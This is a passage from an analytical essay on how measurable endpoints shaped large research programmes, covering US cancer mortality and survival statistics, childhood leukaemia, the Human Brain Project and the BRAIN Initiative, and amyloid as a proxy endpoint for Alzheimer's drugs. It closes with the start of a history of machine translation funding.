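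Overdiagnosis could create that pattern by itself, because harmless cases both raise survival and reduce deaths per diagnosis. Maruvka and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cancers whose incidence had not risen, and still found the link in most of their data, so part of the improvement is probably real. The test does not fully rule out overdiagnosis, because screening could be adding harmless cases to a cancer that is otherwise becoming rarer.

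As Welch and colleagues accepted, none of this applies to survival within a randomised trial. Doctors diagnose both groups in the same way, so a difference in survival comes from the treatment. Survival can therefore be a valid endpoint for comparing two drugs even when it is a poor measure of national progress.

### Who gets credit for the fall since 1991

The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that the cancer death rate has been falling since 1991 and was 34 per cent lower by 2023. The society estimates that 4.8 million more people would have died if the rate had stayed at its peak. Its annual report, *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), puts relative five-year survival at 70 per cent, up from 63 per cent in the mid-1990s. For cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, survival rose from 17 to 35 per cent.

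Survival rates still make headlines. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the report's lead author, Rebecca Siegel, called the 70 per cent figure a "stunning victory" and credited it largely to decades of research. The society was opposing proposed cuts to federal research at the time. The report itself lists less smoking first among the reasons for the fall in deaths, followed by earlier detection and better treatment.

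*Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, by Goddard, Castle and colleagues, estimates how many deaths each kind of advance averted. They used computer models of five cancers to estimate how many people would have died without any advances after 1975, and then added each advance. The National Cancer Institute reports the results in *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024).

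| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | Prevention or screening | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45m | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1.0m | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 0.94m | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 0.36m | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 0.16m | 100% | Almost none |
| All five | 5.94m | 80% | 20% |

The total covers fewer cancers than the American Cancer Society's but is higher, because the models start earlier and assume that lung cancer deaths would have kept climbing if people had not smoked less. Lung cancer also dominates the result. For the other four cancers together, treatment accounts for about 45 per cent of the deaths averted. The five cancers cause less than half of all cancer deaths, and the study leaves out leukaemia, lymphoma and testicular cancer, for which treatment has improved a great deal.

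The discovery behind the largest gain came before the funding surge. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General issued a warning in 1964. Later research on how to help people stop smoking contributed something, but so did taxes, advertising bans and changing social habits. The test for cervical cancer also predates the Act.

The case for crediting the surge is stronger for breast and colorectal cancer. NCI paid for the 1970s trials that showed the value of chemotherapy after breast surgery, and for a trial begun in 1975 that showed that testing stool for blood reduces deaths from colorectal cancer. *The Expanding Pharmaceutical Arsenal in the War on Cancer* (Lichtenberg 2004) counted about 80 cancer drugs in use, only a third of which regulators had approved by 1971. Drug companies paid for much of the later work on these drugs.

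A comparison with Europe is inconclusive. La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli (2021), in *Progress in cancer epidemiology*, estimated that the European Union avoided about 5 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021. This does not show that the American money was unnecessary, because European doctors could use American discoveries. But about a third of those avoided deaths were from stomach cancer, which has been declining for most of a century, and Klausner told the Senate in 1997 that nobody knew why.

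### Whether the spending paid for itself

Economists who put a value on longer life have generally concluded that cancer research is worth its cost. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel of the University of Chicago estimated in 2006 that a permanent 1 per cent reduction in cancer mortality would be worth nearly $500bn to Americans. At that value, spending an extra $100bn would break even if it had a one-in-five chance of achieving the reduction. This calculation shows that even a small success would justify the spending, but it is not evidence that the spending produced one.

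In 2010 Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues estimated that the improvement in American cancer survival between 1988 and 2000 was worth about $1.9tn, and judged that research spending had been a success. Because their estimate was based on survival after diagnosis, any lead-time bias or overdiagnosis they failed to remove would inflate it.

Joseph Unger and colleagues had firmer evidence for a narrower claim. In 2023 they examined 162 randomised trials, run by NCI's national network, in which one treatment had clearly done better than another. They estimated that the better treatments had given Americans 14.2 million extra years of life by 2020, at a federal cost of $326 per year of life gained. The $326 covers the trials, but not the laboratory research behind the drugs, the companies' own spending or patients' treatment. Even if the full cost were a hundred times that, it would be less than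 most health economists think a year of life is worth.

"Unclear returns" is too vague a description of the war on cancer. For most common adult cancers, progress in the first twenty years was slow, and a better measure would not have revealed success against lung or pancreatic cancer. Progress against breast cancer was real by the mid-1980s but hard to see, because the deaths it prevented would have come years later. Since 1991 the fall in mortality has been easy to see, but it has been hard to work out how much of it came from research.

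The dispute probably mattered most for the choice between prevention and treatment. Researchers comparing two drugs had a clear endpoint throughout, but NCI had nothing comparable for deciding whether its next $100m should go to chemotherapy or to helping people stop smoking. Five-year survival was a poor guide because someone who never gets lung cancer does not appear in survival statistics, so a funder who relies on those statistics will undervalue prevention. *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years* similarly found that prevention and cheap screening tests had reduced mortality most, although funders had given prevention research comparatively little money.

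### Childhood leukaemia

Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common cancer in children, had a much better measure of success. It is a cancer of the blood-forming cells that usually kills within months if untreated. Doctors can count the leukaemic cells in a bone marrow sample under a microscope, so they know within weeks whether a combination of drugs is working. Most relapses happen within a few years, so a child who is well after five years has probably recovered for good. Lead-time bias is small because doctors do not screen healthy children for the disease.

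From 1955, NCI paid groups of hospitals to treat patients according to shared written plans, so hospitals that saw only a few cases a year could contribute to the same experiments. A typical trial compared the best existing treatment with a version that changed one part of it, and the better of the two became the standard for the next trial.

In the early 1960s fewer than one child in ten with this leukaemia survived for five years. In 1997 Klausner put the cure rate at 70 to 80 per cent, and about nine in ten now survive. Mortality data confirm the improvement. Bailar and Gornik found that death rates for every major type of childhood cancer had fallen by about half since the 1970s, and they attributed the better outlook for children and young adults entirely to treatment.

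This success could hardly change the national death rate. Cancer killed 1,699 American children under 15 in 1993, out of nearly 530,000 cancer deaths at all ages, so saving all of these children would have lowered the total by 0.3 per cent. Survival figures also left out some of the harm to the children. Jan van Eys, a children's cancer specialist in Texas, wrote in reply to Bailar and Smith that survivors faced a growing risk of second cancers and that lasting harm from treatment was inevitable.

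The funding surge does not fully explain this success either. By the late 1960s, doctors at St Jude hospital in Memphis were already curing about half of their patients with this leukaemia, and results like theirs helped persuade Congress that more money could defeat cancer in general. The disease also responds unusually well to drugs. Acute myeloid leukaemia in adults, a related disease, was assessed with the same kind of marrow test and studied in trials by many of the same hospital groups, but only about a third of patients with it survive for five years.

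## Brain research in Europe and the United States

Cancer researchers argued about which statistics to trust, but they agreed that fewer people should die of cancer. Neuroscientists who want to understand the brain have no such outcome to count, and they disagree about what understanding it would mean. In 2013 the European Union and the United States each launched a large programme aimed, roughly, at understanding the brain. The European Human Brain Project set out to simulate the brain on a computer, while the American BRAIN Initiative paid mainly for better research tools.

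### The promise of a simulated brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, proposed in a 2009 talk to simulate all 86 billion neurons (nerve cells) in the human brain and the 100 trillion synapses through which they signal. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, as quoted in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. He expected the simulation to help test drugs, replace some animal experiments and explain brain disorders. His Blue Brain Project was still working on a small column of a rat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain.

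In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's plan for one of two "flagship" awards of about €1bn each over ten years. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, list scientific vision, impact on society and the size of the research community among the selection criteria, but do not mention any requirement to show that the method had already worked on the rat. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the project would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal", according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

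The project eventually received €607m, including €406m from the EU. The Commission had planned to provide about half of the €1bn and leave the rest to national governments and other partners, so most of the shortfall was in the partners' share.

### The revolt and the change of aims

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut most of the project's cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception, and eighteen laboratories left. On 7 July, 154 neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which criticised the project's narrow approach and the quality of its governance. The signatories threatened to boycott the partner projects that were supposed to provide half the project's funding. By September the letter had more than 750 signatures.

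Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent, two neuroscientists who had initially joined the project, argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. Nobody had a detailed map of the brain's connections, and the project had not stated any biological hypotheses to test. Supporters pointed out that biologists had once criticised the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and that its problems were mostly technological.

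A committee of 27 scientists then tried to mediate. In March 2015 all but two of them sided with the critics on almost every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, that some of it went to their own projects, and that Markram sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. The mediators also called the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain", as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). They asked for fewer activities and for concrete objectives achievable in the time available.

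The project replaced its executive committee with a larger board, restored cognitive neuroscience and concentrated on building shared digital tools for brain research. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (2024) states that the project responded to the recommendations in full. Science|Business' *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract* reports that Peter Dayan, one of the mediators, disagreed, saying that the project had adopted much of the governance advice but that only a "minor-to-modest fraction" of the scientific advice had led to meaningful change.

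When the project ended in September 2023, it had not simulated a whole human brain at the level of cells. The five experts who wrote the Commission's assessment credited the project with a detailed three-dimensional atlas containing more than 200 maps of brain areas, two computer systems modelled on the brain, and over 3,000 publications. They gave most weight to EBRAINS, an online collection of data, models and software to which the Commission has given another €38m. They also acknowledged that the brain "is still not fully understood".

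The project exceeded its targets on nine of the 15 performance indicators it had set itself, especially those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. These were reasonable measures of whether researchers wanted the tools, but poor measures of how well the project understood the brain. Frégnac was disappointed with the scientific results: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

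One part of the project did have a clear endpoint. In 2019 Viktor Jirsa and colleagues began a trial with 356 epilepsy patients in France to test whether computer models of their brains could make surgery more successful. Surgeons can count how many patients stop having seizures, even if nobody agrees on how well the models explain the brain. The results were still unpublished when the experts wrote their assessment.

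### Tools first in the United States

President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013. NIH asked a group of neuroscientists to plan its part, and they spent over a year consulting colleagues. Their report, *BRAIN 2025* (2014), recommended concentrating on technology for five years and then using it to make discoveries for another five. One of its seven goals was to develop theory, but most of the others called for better ways to identify, map, record or control brain cells.

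Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues explained in *The BRAIN Initiative* (2015) that the available technology had often held neuroscience back. Researchers could study single cells in detail or the whole brain coarsely, but could not see well what happened in circuits of thousands or millions of neurons. The initiative's planners expected small groups in hundreds of laboratories to make the discoveries, so they chose problems to work on without specifying the answers.

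The planners asked for $4.5bn over the ten fiscal years from 2016 to 2025, according to R&D World. NIH received about $4.3bn.

| Fiscal year | NIH budget for the BRAIN Initiative |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $46m |
| 2015 | $85m |
| 2016 | $150m |
| 2017 | $260m |
| 2018 | $400m |
| 2019 | $429m |
| 2020 | $500m |
| 2021 | $560m |
| 2022 | $620m |
| 2023 | $680m |
| 2024 | $402m |
| 2025 | $321m |
| 2026 | $429m |

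The cuts had more to do with budget law than with results. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* shows that part of the money came from NIH's regular budget and part from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set each year's extra payment in advance. When the Cures Act payment rose by $298m in 2023, Congress cut the regular funding by $238m. The payment fell by $278m the next year, as scheduled, but Congress did not restore the regular funding.

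The budget recovered in 2026, but $195m of that year's funding came from the Cures Act, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS and CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). The Act's payments ended with that fiscal year, in September. Regular funding at its 2026 level would provide only about $234m a year, and The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* describes an appeal to replace the lost money. The initiative's new ten-year plan began as a survey of about 100 researchers who work for it, whereas outside neuroscientists led the earlier planning, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*.

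### What would count as understanding

The American planners wanted "a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function", which is no easier to check than the European aim. Neuroscientists would accept different kinds of evidence for it.

Markram's team planned to measure its success by comparing simulated circuits with experimental data, and robots controlled by simulated brains with animals and people. These comparisons could have been a useful measure of progress, but the team did not say how close a match would be enough. Critics objected that even a perfect copy of a brain might explain nothing, just as copying a computer atom by atom would not explain its software.

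The number of simulated neurons is a poor measure. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai described a simulation with up to 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain and the number Markram had promised. But it was not the detailed model he had in mind, because they had used highly simplified neurons and estimated the connections from brain scans that cannot show individual cells.

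Another standard is whether a model can predict how neurons will respond to something new. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on the brain activity of mice watching videos, and the network predicted how neurons in other mice would respond to videos that were not in its training data. Such predictions are easy to score, and researchers can compare rival models on the same data. However, a large network that predicts well may be almost as hard to understand as the brain tissue it models.

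According to *BRAIN 2025*, understanding a circuit requires identifying its cells, mapping their connections, observing their activity during behaviour and changing that activity to see what happens. It also requires knowing the algorithms, the step-by-step procedures the circuit uses to process information. Researchers can count cells, connections and recordings, but they have no comparable way to measure how much of an algorithm they have found.

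Patients may care more about treatment, which has much clearer endpoints. But a treatment can work even if no one can explain it. Since the 1990s, surgeons have reduced tremor in Parkinson's patients by stimulating parts of the brain with implanted electrodes, and researchers still disagree about exactly why this works.

### What researchers can count

Scientists have made rapid progress on several things that *BRAIN 2025* asked for, including recording more neurons at once. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated that the number of neurons recorded simultaneously in electrical recordings had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s, reaching a few hundred. Ten years later, Jeffrey Demas and colleagues used a microscope to record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the microscope detected changes in calcium,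 which lag behind a neuron's electrical signals. At that scale it also took only about two images a second, while a single electrical signal lasts about a thousandth of a second.

Cell types are harder to count than the genome project's bases, which were unambiguous, because researchers have to decide what a type is. Jorgenson and colleagues admitted in 2015 that neuroscientists had no agreed definition. In 2023 Zizhen Yao and colleagues used gene activity in about 4 million cells to catalogue the whole mouse brain, sorting the cells into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. The catalogue is a major achievement, but a funder could report 34 types or 5,322 from the same data.

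A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make a detailed one, researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes.

| Connectome | Published | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons |
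| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons, about 50m synapses |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | About 200,000 cells, including roughly 84,000 neurons, and 523m synapses |

The mouse researchers also recorded about 75,000 neurons in the same piece of cortex while the animal watched videos, so they could compare the neurons' wiring with their activity. But the piece was only about one five-hundredth of the brain, and people had fully checked only a small share of the neurons.

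Correcting the fly connectome took about 33 years of human labour. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so at the same rate per neuron it would take over 16,000 years, and mouse neurons are also much larger. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a whole mouse connectome would cost between about $7.5bn and $21.7bn. Even the lower figure is well above NIH's total spending on the BRAIN Initiative. However, most of the estimate was for correcting errors, so better software could greatly reduce the cost.

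### Measure, management or theory

Bad governance is the best explanation for the revolt in Europe. The scientists who objected had seen a few people cut their colleagues' work and direct money to their own. The US initiative had an equally vague final aim, but neuroscientists wrote its plan, projects were chosen through ordinary peer review, and no similar revolt followed. The lack of a success criterion therefore cannot have been enough to cause a revolt.

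The other European flagship, which develops uses for the material graphene, had the same funder and a similar budget but avoided serious controversy. Scientific American attributes this partly to decentralised management and partly to a strict engineering mission that did not require large advances in basic knowledge. Since the graphene project had both advantages, a comparison with the brain project cannot show which mattered more.

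Even with better governance, Markram would not have simulated a human brain by 2023. His plan depended on the theory that enough biological detail, correctly assembled, would reproduce what the brain does. In October 2015 he and his colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The human brain has nearly 3 million times as many, and most of the data needed to connect them in a simulation did not exist.

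The lack of a clear measure of success probably did the most harm before the project began. The Commission could have funded the rat simulation first and required it to predict the results of experiments its builders had not used. A failure would have cost far less than €607m, and a success would have given sceptical neuroscientists a reason to join. Once the Commission had made the large award, the project's leaders could go on promising a simulated human brain for some time without having to pass any intermediate test.

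The American focus on tools better suited a field without an agreed theory, because researchers can test a new microscope or electrode even when they disagree about how the brain works. It is harder to say how much more the initiative achieved for its money, because NIH spent several times as much as the Human Brain Project and some of the best-known results also had other sponsors. An American intelligence research agency, for example, was a main funder of the mouse cortex map.

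Countable results did not protect the initiative's budget either. Its two years of cuts came just as researchers were publishing the mouse cell catalogue and the fly connectome.

### From maps to understanding

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the methods of neuroscience could explain something that people already understood. They chose the processor chip from an early video game console and simulated it running three games, including Donkey Kong. They had a complete map of its connections and could record every transistor and disable them one at a time. Some transistors were essential to only one game. These carried out simple operations that the chip used for many purposes, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some were specialised for Donkey Kong. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processed information. The result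 shows that researchers can have complete data and still not answer the main question, although the same methods may still work in neuroscience, because a brain differs from a chip in many ways.

Researchers have had a map of the roundworm's 302 neurons for forty years and still cannot reliably predict its behaviour from it. The map does not show how strong each connection is, or how chemicals released elsewhere in the body change a neuron's response.

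Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly connectome to build a computer model in which every neuron followed the same simple rule. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments on living flies confirmed its main predictions. The model also identified a circuit that flies use to groom their antennae. In both cases the researchers were studying a specific behaviour that they could switch on and off in a real fly.

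## Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid marker

Neuroscientists have no agreed measure of how well they understand the brain, but those working on Alzheimer's disease have had a measurable target. Alzheimer's, the most common cause of dementia, slowly destroys memory, judgement and finally the ability to live without help. Patients have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains, and doctors can measure the amount with a scan. Drug developers set out to remove the amyloid and eventually succeeded, but researchers still disagree about how much this helps patients.

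### The 2025 goal and the money

The National Alzheimer's Project Act, which became law in January 2011, required the US health department to write a national plan. The first version, published in May 2012, set the goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's and related dementias by 2025. The goal did not specify how much a treatment must help to count as effective.

The department's own assessment was therefore bound to be vague. HHS's *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) describes the disease as "not yet entirely preventable or treatable" but reports significant progress. As evidence, it cites two approved drugs, the only treatments on its list, along with two blood tests and more than 80 regions of the genome linked to the disease.

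NIH spent $445m on Alzheimer's research in 2011, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Realizing the National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2026). From 2015 the total also includes related dementias, and it rose from $631m that year to $2.87bn in 2020 and $3.86bn in 2024, according to Hodes and Adams's *Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias Research Update* (2026). The Alzheimer's Association's *$100 Million Increase for Alzheimer's and Dementia Research Signed into Law* (2026) puts the 2026 total at about $3.9bn. Small changes since 2024 mean little, because NIH changed its accounting in 2025 to reduce double counting (NIH, 2026).

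### Why researchers chose amyloid

Cells produce amyloid by cutting up a larger protein, and the fragments can stick together in plaques between neurons. The strongest evidence that they cause Alzheimer's is genetic. The gene for the larger protein is on chromosome 21, and people with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of that chromosome. More than 90 per cent of them develop dementia, mostly Alzheimer's and usually by their fifties. Rare mutations that affect how cells make amyloid also cause the disease unusually early.

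In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that amyloid starts a chain of damage in which a second protein, tau, forms tangles inside neurons, the neurons die and memory fails. If they were right, removing amyloid early enough should slow the disease or stop it.

To measure amyloid, doctors inject a radioactive tracer that sticks to the plaques, and a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner detects where it has collected. Researchers express the result in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for healthy young adults and 100 is the average for typical patients with Alzheimer's dementia. The FDA approved the first amyloid tracer in 2012. A scan can show within months whether a drug is removing plaque, whereas a trial needs many more patients and a year or more to show whether the drug slows mental decline.

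There were always reasons to doubt amyloid as a proxy. Perhaps a quarter of people in their seventies have plaques but normal memory, and tau tracks symptoms more closely than amyloid does. Hodes and Adams also point out that most patients diagnosed with Alzheimer's have more than one kind of brain damage. Even if amyloid starts the disease, removing it may do little once the later damage is under way.

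The amyloid scan was more reliable for choosing patients. In one large trial of bapineuzumab, an early amyloid drug, more than a third of the scanned participants had too little amyloid to support an Alzheimer's diagnosis, so no amyloid drug could have helped them.

### Accelerated approval and aducanumab

The FDA normally requires evidence that a drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. In 1992, largely because of AIDS, it introduced a faster route called accelerated approval. This lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a proxy measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

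Aducanumab, made by the American company Biogen, was the first amyloid drug to take this route. It is an antibody that attaches to amyloid and helps the immune system clear it. Biogen tested it in two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 people in the early stages of the disease. In March 2019 the company stopped both because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. More complete data later showed that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, while patients on the high dose in ENGAGE had declined 2 per cent faster. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease* describes the two results as discordant. Biogen argued that too few patients in ENGAGE had received the full dose for long enough.

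In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The following June the agency approved the drug anyway, on the grounds that it removed amyloid. The advisers had not voted on whether amyloid was an acceptable proxy. Three of them resigned in protest over the approval.

Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay only for patients in trials, and few people took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen abandoned the drug and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the FDA had been right to rely on the proxy. The company said it was moving the money to other Alzheimer's treatments and that safety and efficacy were not the reason.

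### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two later antibodies had better evidence. Lecanemab, from Biogen and the Japanese company Eisai, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July, after a large trial confirmed a benefit. Donanemab, from Eli Lilly, received full approval in July 2024.

The lecanemab trial used the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB) as its main scale. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then scores six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3. The maximum total is 18, and higher scores are worse. The donanemab trial used a different main scale but also reported CDR-SB. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026) compares the results.

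| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Duration | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Difference on main scale | 0.45 of 18 points | 3.25 of 144 points* |
| Difference on CDR-SB | 0.45 points | 0.67 points* |
| Slower decline on CDR-SB | 27% | 36%* |
| Brain swelling, drug against placebo | 12.6% against 1.7% | 24.0% against 2.1% |

*Patients with low or medium levels of tau.

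Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but both drugs can also cause bleeding in the brain, and a few patients have died. The risk is highest for people with two copies of the APOE ε4 gene variant, and European regulators have excluded them from treatment.

### Whether the difference matters to patients

*Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that patients in the lecanemab trial worsened by 1.66 points on placebo and 1.21 on the drug. The drug group's decline was therefore 0.45 points, or 27 per cent, smaller. If decline was steady, treated patients took 18 months to worsen as much as untreated patients did in about 13. But the two groups' final scores, 4.41 and 4.86, differed by only 9 per cent. Hardy has written that the argument over whether these drugs slow the disease is settled. Kurkinen (2024), in *Anti-amyloid therapies do not slow Alzheimer's disease progression*,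 accused supporters of misreading the data and miscalculating the benefit.

*The Centiloid Scale in Amyloid PET Imaging* puts the smallest change that matters to a patient at about 1 point on CDR-SB for mild impairment and 2 points for mild dementia. Both drugs fall short of these thresholds. But in an 18-month trial where untreated patients worsened by only 1.66 points on average, even a drug that stopped the disease completely would have missed the 2-point threshold. To reach the 1-point threshold, a drug would have had to slow decline by 60 per cent. Santos and da Silva add that these thresholds come from drugs that relieve symptoms and may therefore undervalue a drug that changes the course of the disease.

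In April 2026 an influential Cochrane review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, supported the sceptics. It pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants and called the average effect on memory and dementia severity trivial. The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid did not seem to bring meaningful benefits and that researchers should look for drugs that work in other ways.

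Critics objected that the review averaged results across seven antibodies. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, argued that the average hides real differences between the drugs. (One of these researchers works for the Alzheimer's Association, which campaigns for research funding.) *Beyond the Cochrane review* also objected that older, failed antibodies diluted the effect of the approved ones. Santos and da Silva found that four of the seven removed plaque incompletely or not at all, so the average cannot show what happens when a drug does remove it. The reviewers replied, in a response published with *Letter to the editor*, that some of the earlier antibodies had removed amyloid too, and that the review had also analysed each drug separately.

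A better test of the proxy is whether the drugs that removed more amyloid slowed decline more. In *Estimated effects of amyloid reduction on cognitive change*, Ackley, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined earlier evidence with the newer trials and concluded that lowering amyloid has a small benefit. Santos and da Silva report this estimate as roughly 0.06 CDR-SB points for every 10 centiloids removed. Applying that rate to the trials in which plaque fell substantially gives the following predictions.

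| Trial | Centiloids removed, relative to placebo | Predicted benefit | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donanemab* | 88 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gantenerumab, first trial | 66 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 64 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Lecanemab | 59 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Gantenerumab, second trial | 56 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 54 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

*Patients with low or medium levels of tau.

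The fit is fair except for ENGAGE, but it isn't an independent check because Ackley and colleagues used several of these trials to make their estimate. The benefits in the two gantenerumab trials were also small enough to be due to chance. If the rate is right, a drug would have to remove about 167 centiloids to produce a 1-point benefit during a trial, more than twice the roughly 78 that patients on lecanemab started with. Amyloid therefore looks like a proxy that predicts the direction of a drug's effect but greatly exaggerates its size. Patients can keep declining at nearly three-quarters of the usual speed even when their scans return to normal.

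The benefit might grow with time. Both companies kept treating patients after the main trials and gave the drug to those who had been on placebo. After three years, people who started lecanemab early had about a 30 per cent lower risk of worsening than those who started late, and the late starters had not caught up. The figure for donanemab was 27 per cent, using a different definition of worsening. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports five-year lecanemab data showing a 36 per cent lower risk of moving to the next stage of the disease, but the comparison was with patients from other studies rather than a randomised control group. Santos and da Silva point out that decline among treated patients has not slowed further.

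### People without symptoms and other targets

If amyloid does its harm early, the drugs should work better in people who have plaques but no symptoms. The first large trial of this idea, A4, gave such people solanezumab or placebo for about four and a half years. *Change in Digital Cognitive Test Performance between Solanezumab and Placebo Groups* confirms that the drug did not help their thinking. But solanezumab does not remove plaque, and amyloid rose in both groups, only slightly less in the treated one. Ackley, Flanders and colleagues (2025) tried to test amyloid as a proxy with these data in *Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal*, but their result was too imprecise to be useful. They want companies to release patient-level data from trials of drugs that do remove plaque. Trials of donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3) and lecanemab (AHEAD 3-45) in people without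 symptoms should be far more informative, but neither had reported results by September 2026.

Biogen is also testing diranersen, which reduces how much tau cells make. In November 2026 it announced that patients on a 60 mg dose had declined 38 per cent more slowly over 96 weeks, a difference of 1.09 points on CDR-SB. This would be more than either approved antibody achieved, but the evidence is much weaker. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that the trial missed its main endpoint and that some of the placebo group had received the drug by 96 weeks. *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* (Bell, 2026) notes that higher doses did no better, which is hard to explain if lowering tau caused the benefit.

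AR1001, a daily pill meant to increase blood flow to the brain, did not beat placebo convincingly in a trial of 1,535 people, pharmaphorum reports. Its Korean maker, AriBio, emphasised a 31 per cent slowing among patients who took no other Alzheimer's drugs.

### Whether the marker helped or delayed progress

Critics of the amyloid hypothesis say that it crowded out other ideas. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen researchers with other theories, who described years of rejected grants and papers. The amyloid scan could have made this worse even if no one gamed it in the way Goodhart's law describes. It can show which of two antibodies removes more plaque, but it cannot be used to compare an antibody with a drug for inflammation or with treatment for high blood pressure. Hodes and Adams now list intensive blood pressure control among the ways to prevent dementia,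 but a funder who ranked projects by plaque removal would have had no reason to support it.

The marker also made failure easier to explain away. When an antibody did not help patients, supporters could say that it had removed too little plaque or that doctors had given it too late. Some of these explanations were probably right. Santos and da Silva report that amyloid fell below the cut-off for a positive scan in about 80 per cent of patients on donanemab and 67 per cent on lecanemab, but in just over a quarter on gantenerumab, which failed, though the cut-offs differed slightly. Even so, such explanations kept companies running large trials of one idea for over a decade. It is harder to show that another idea would have succeeded sooner, since several antibodies against tau have also failed and the FDA approved the first tau scan only in 2020.

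The case for the marker is that two drugs now slow Alzheimer's, though only modestly, whereas none did in 2012. Scans helped the companies enrol people who had plaques and choose doses that removed them. Without scans, the companies might have given up after the early failures or kept testing drugs in patients without plaques.

The federal funding surge was only partly responsible for these drugs. Companies paid for all 17 trials in the Cochrane review, and both the amyloid hypothesis and the first approved tracer came before most of the increase. NIH-funded research contributed more directly to the new blood tests. Federal money has also supported a wider range of treatments than the crowding-out argument implies. Hodes and Adams report that an NIH programme has brought 25 new drug candidates into human trials, whose targets include tau, inflammation and metabolism as well as amyloid. Only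 one has reached the final stage of testing.

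## How a shared test revived funding for speech recognition and machine translation

Unlike Alzheimer's researchers, who had a measure early on and argued about how much it meant, researchers in machine translation and speech recognition had funding before they had any agreed measure. They lost most of that funding in the late 1960s, and it returned in the 1980s after a defence agency gave them a shared test. The problem stayed the same, since people spoke and wrote in 1986 much as they had in 1966. This history is therefore closer to a before-and-after comparison than cases where a measure existed from the start.

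### The end of the first machine translation programme

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The sentences were short and the organisers had picked them in advance, but the translations were readable. Federal agencies spent about $20m on machine translation and related work over the next decade.

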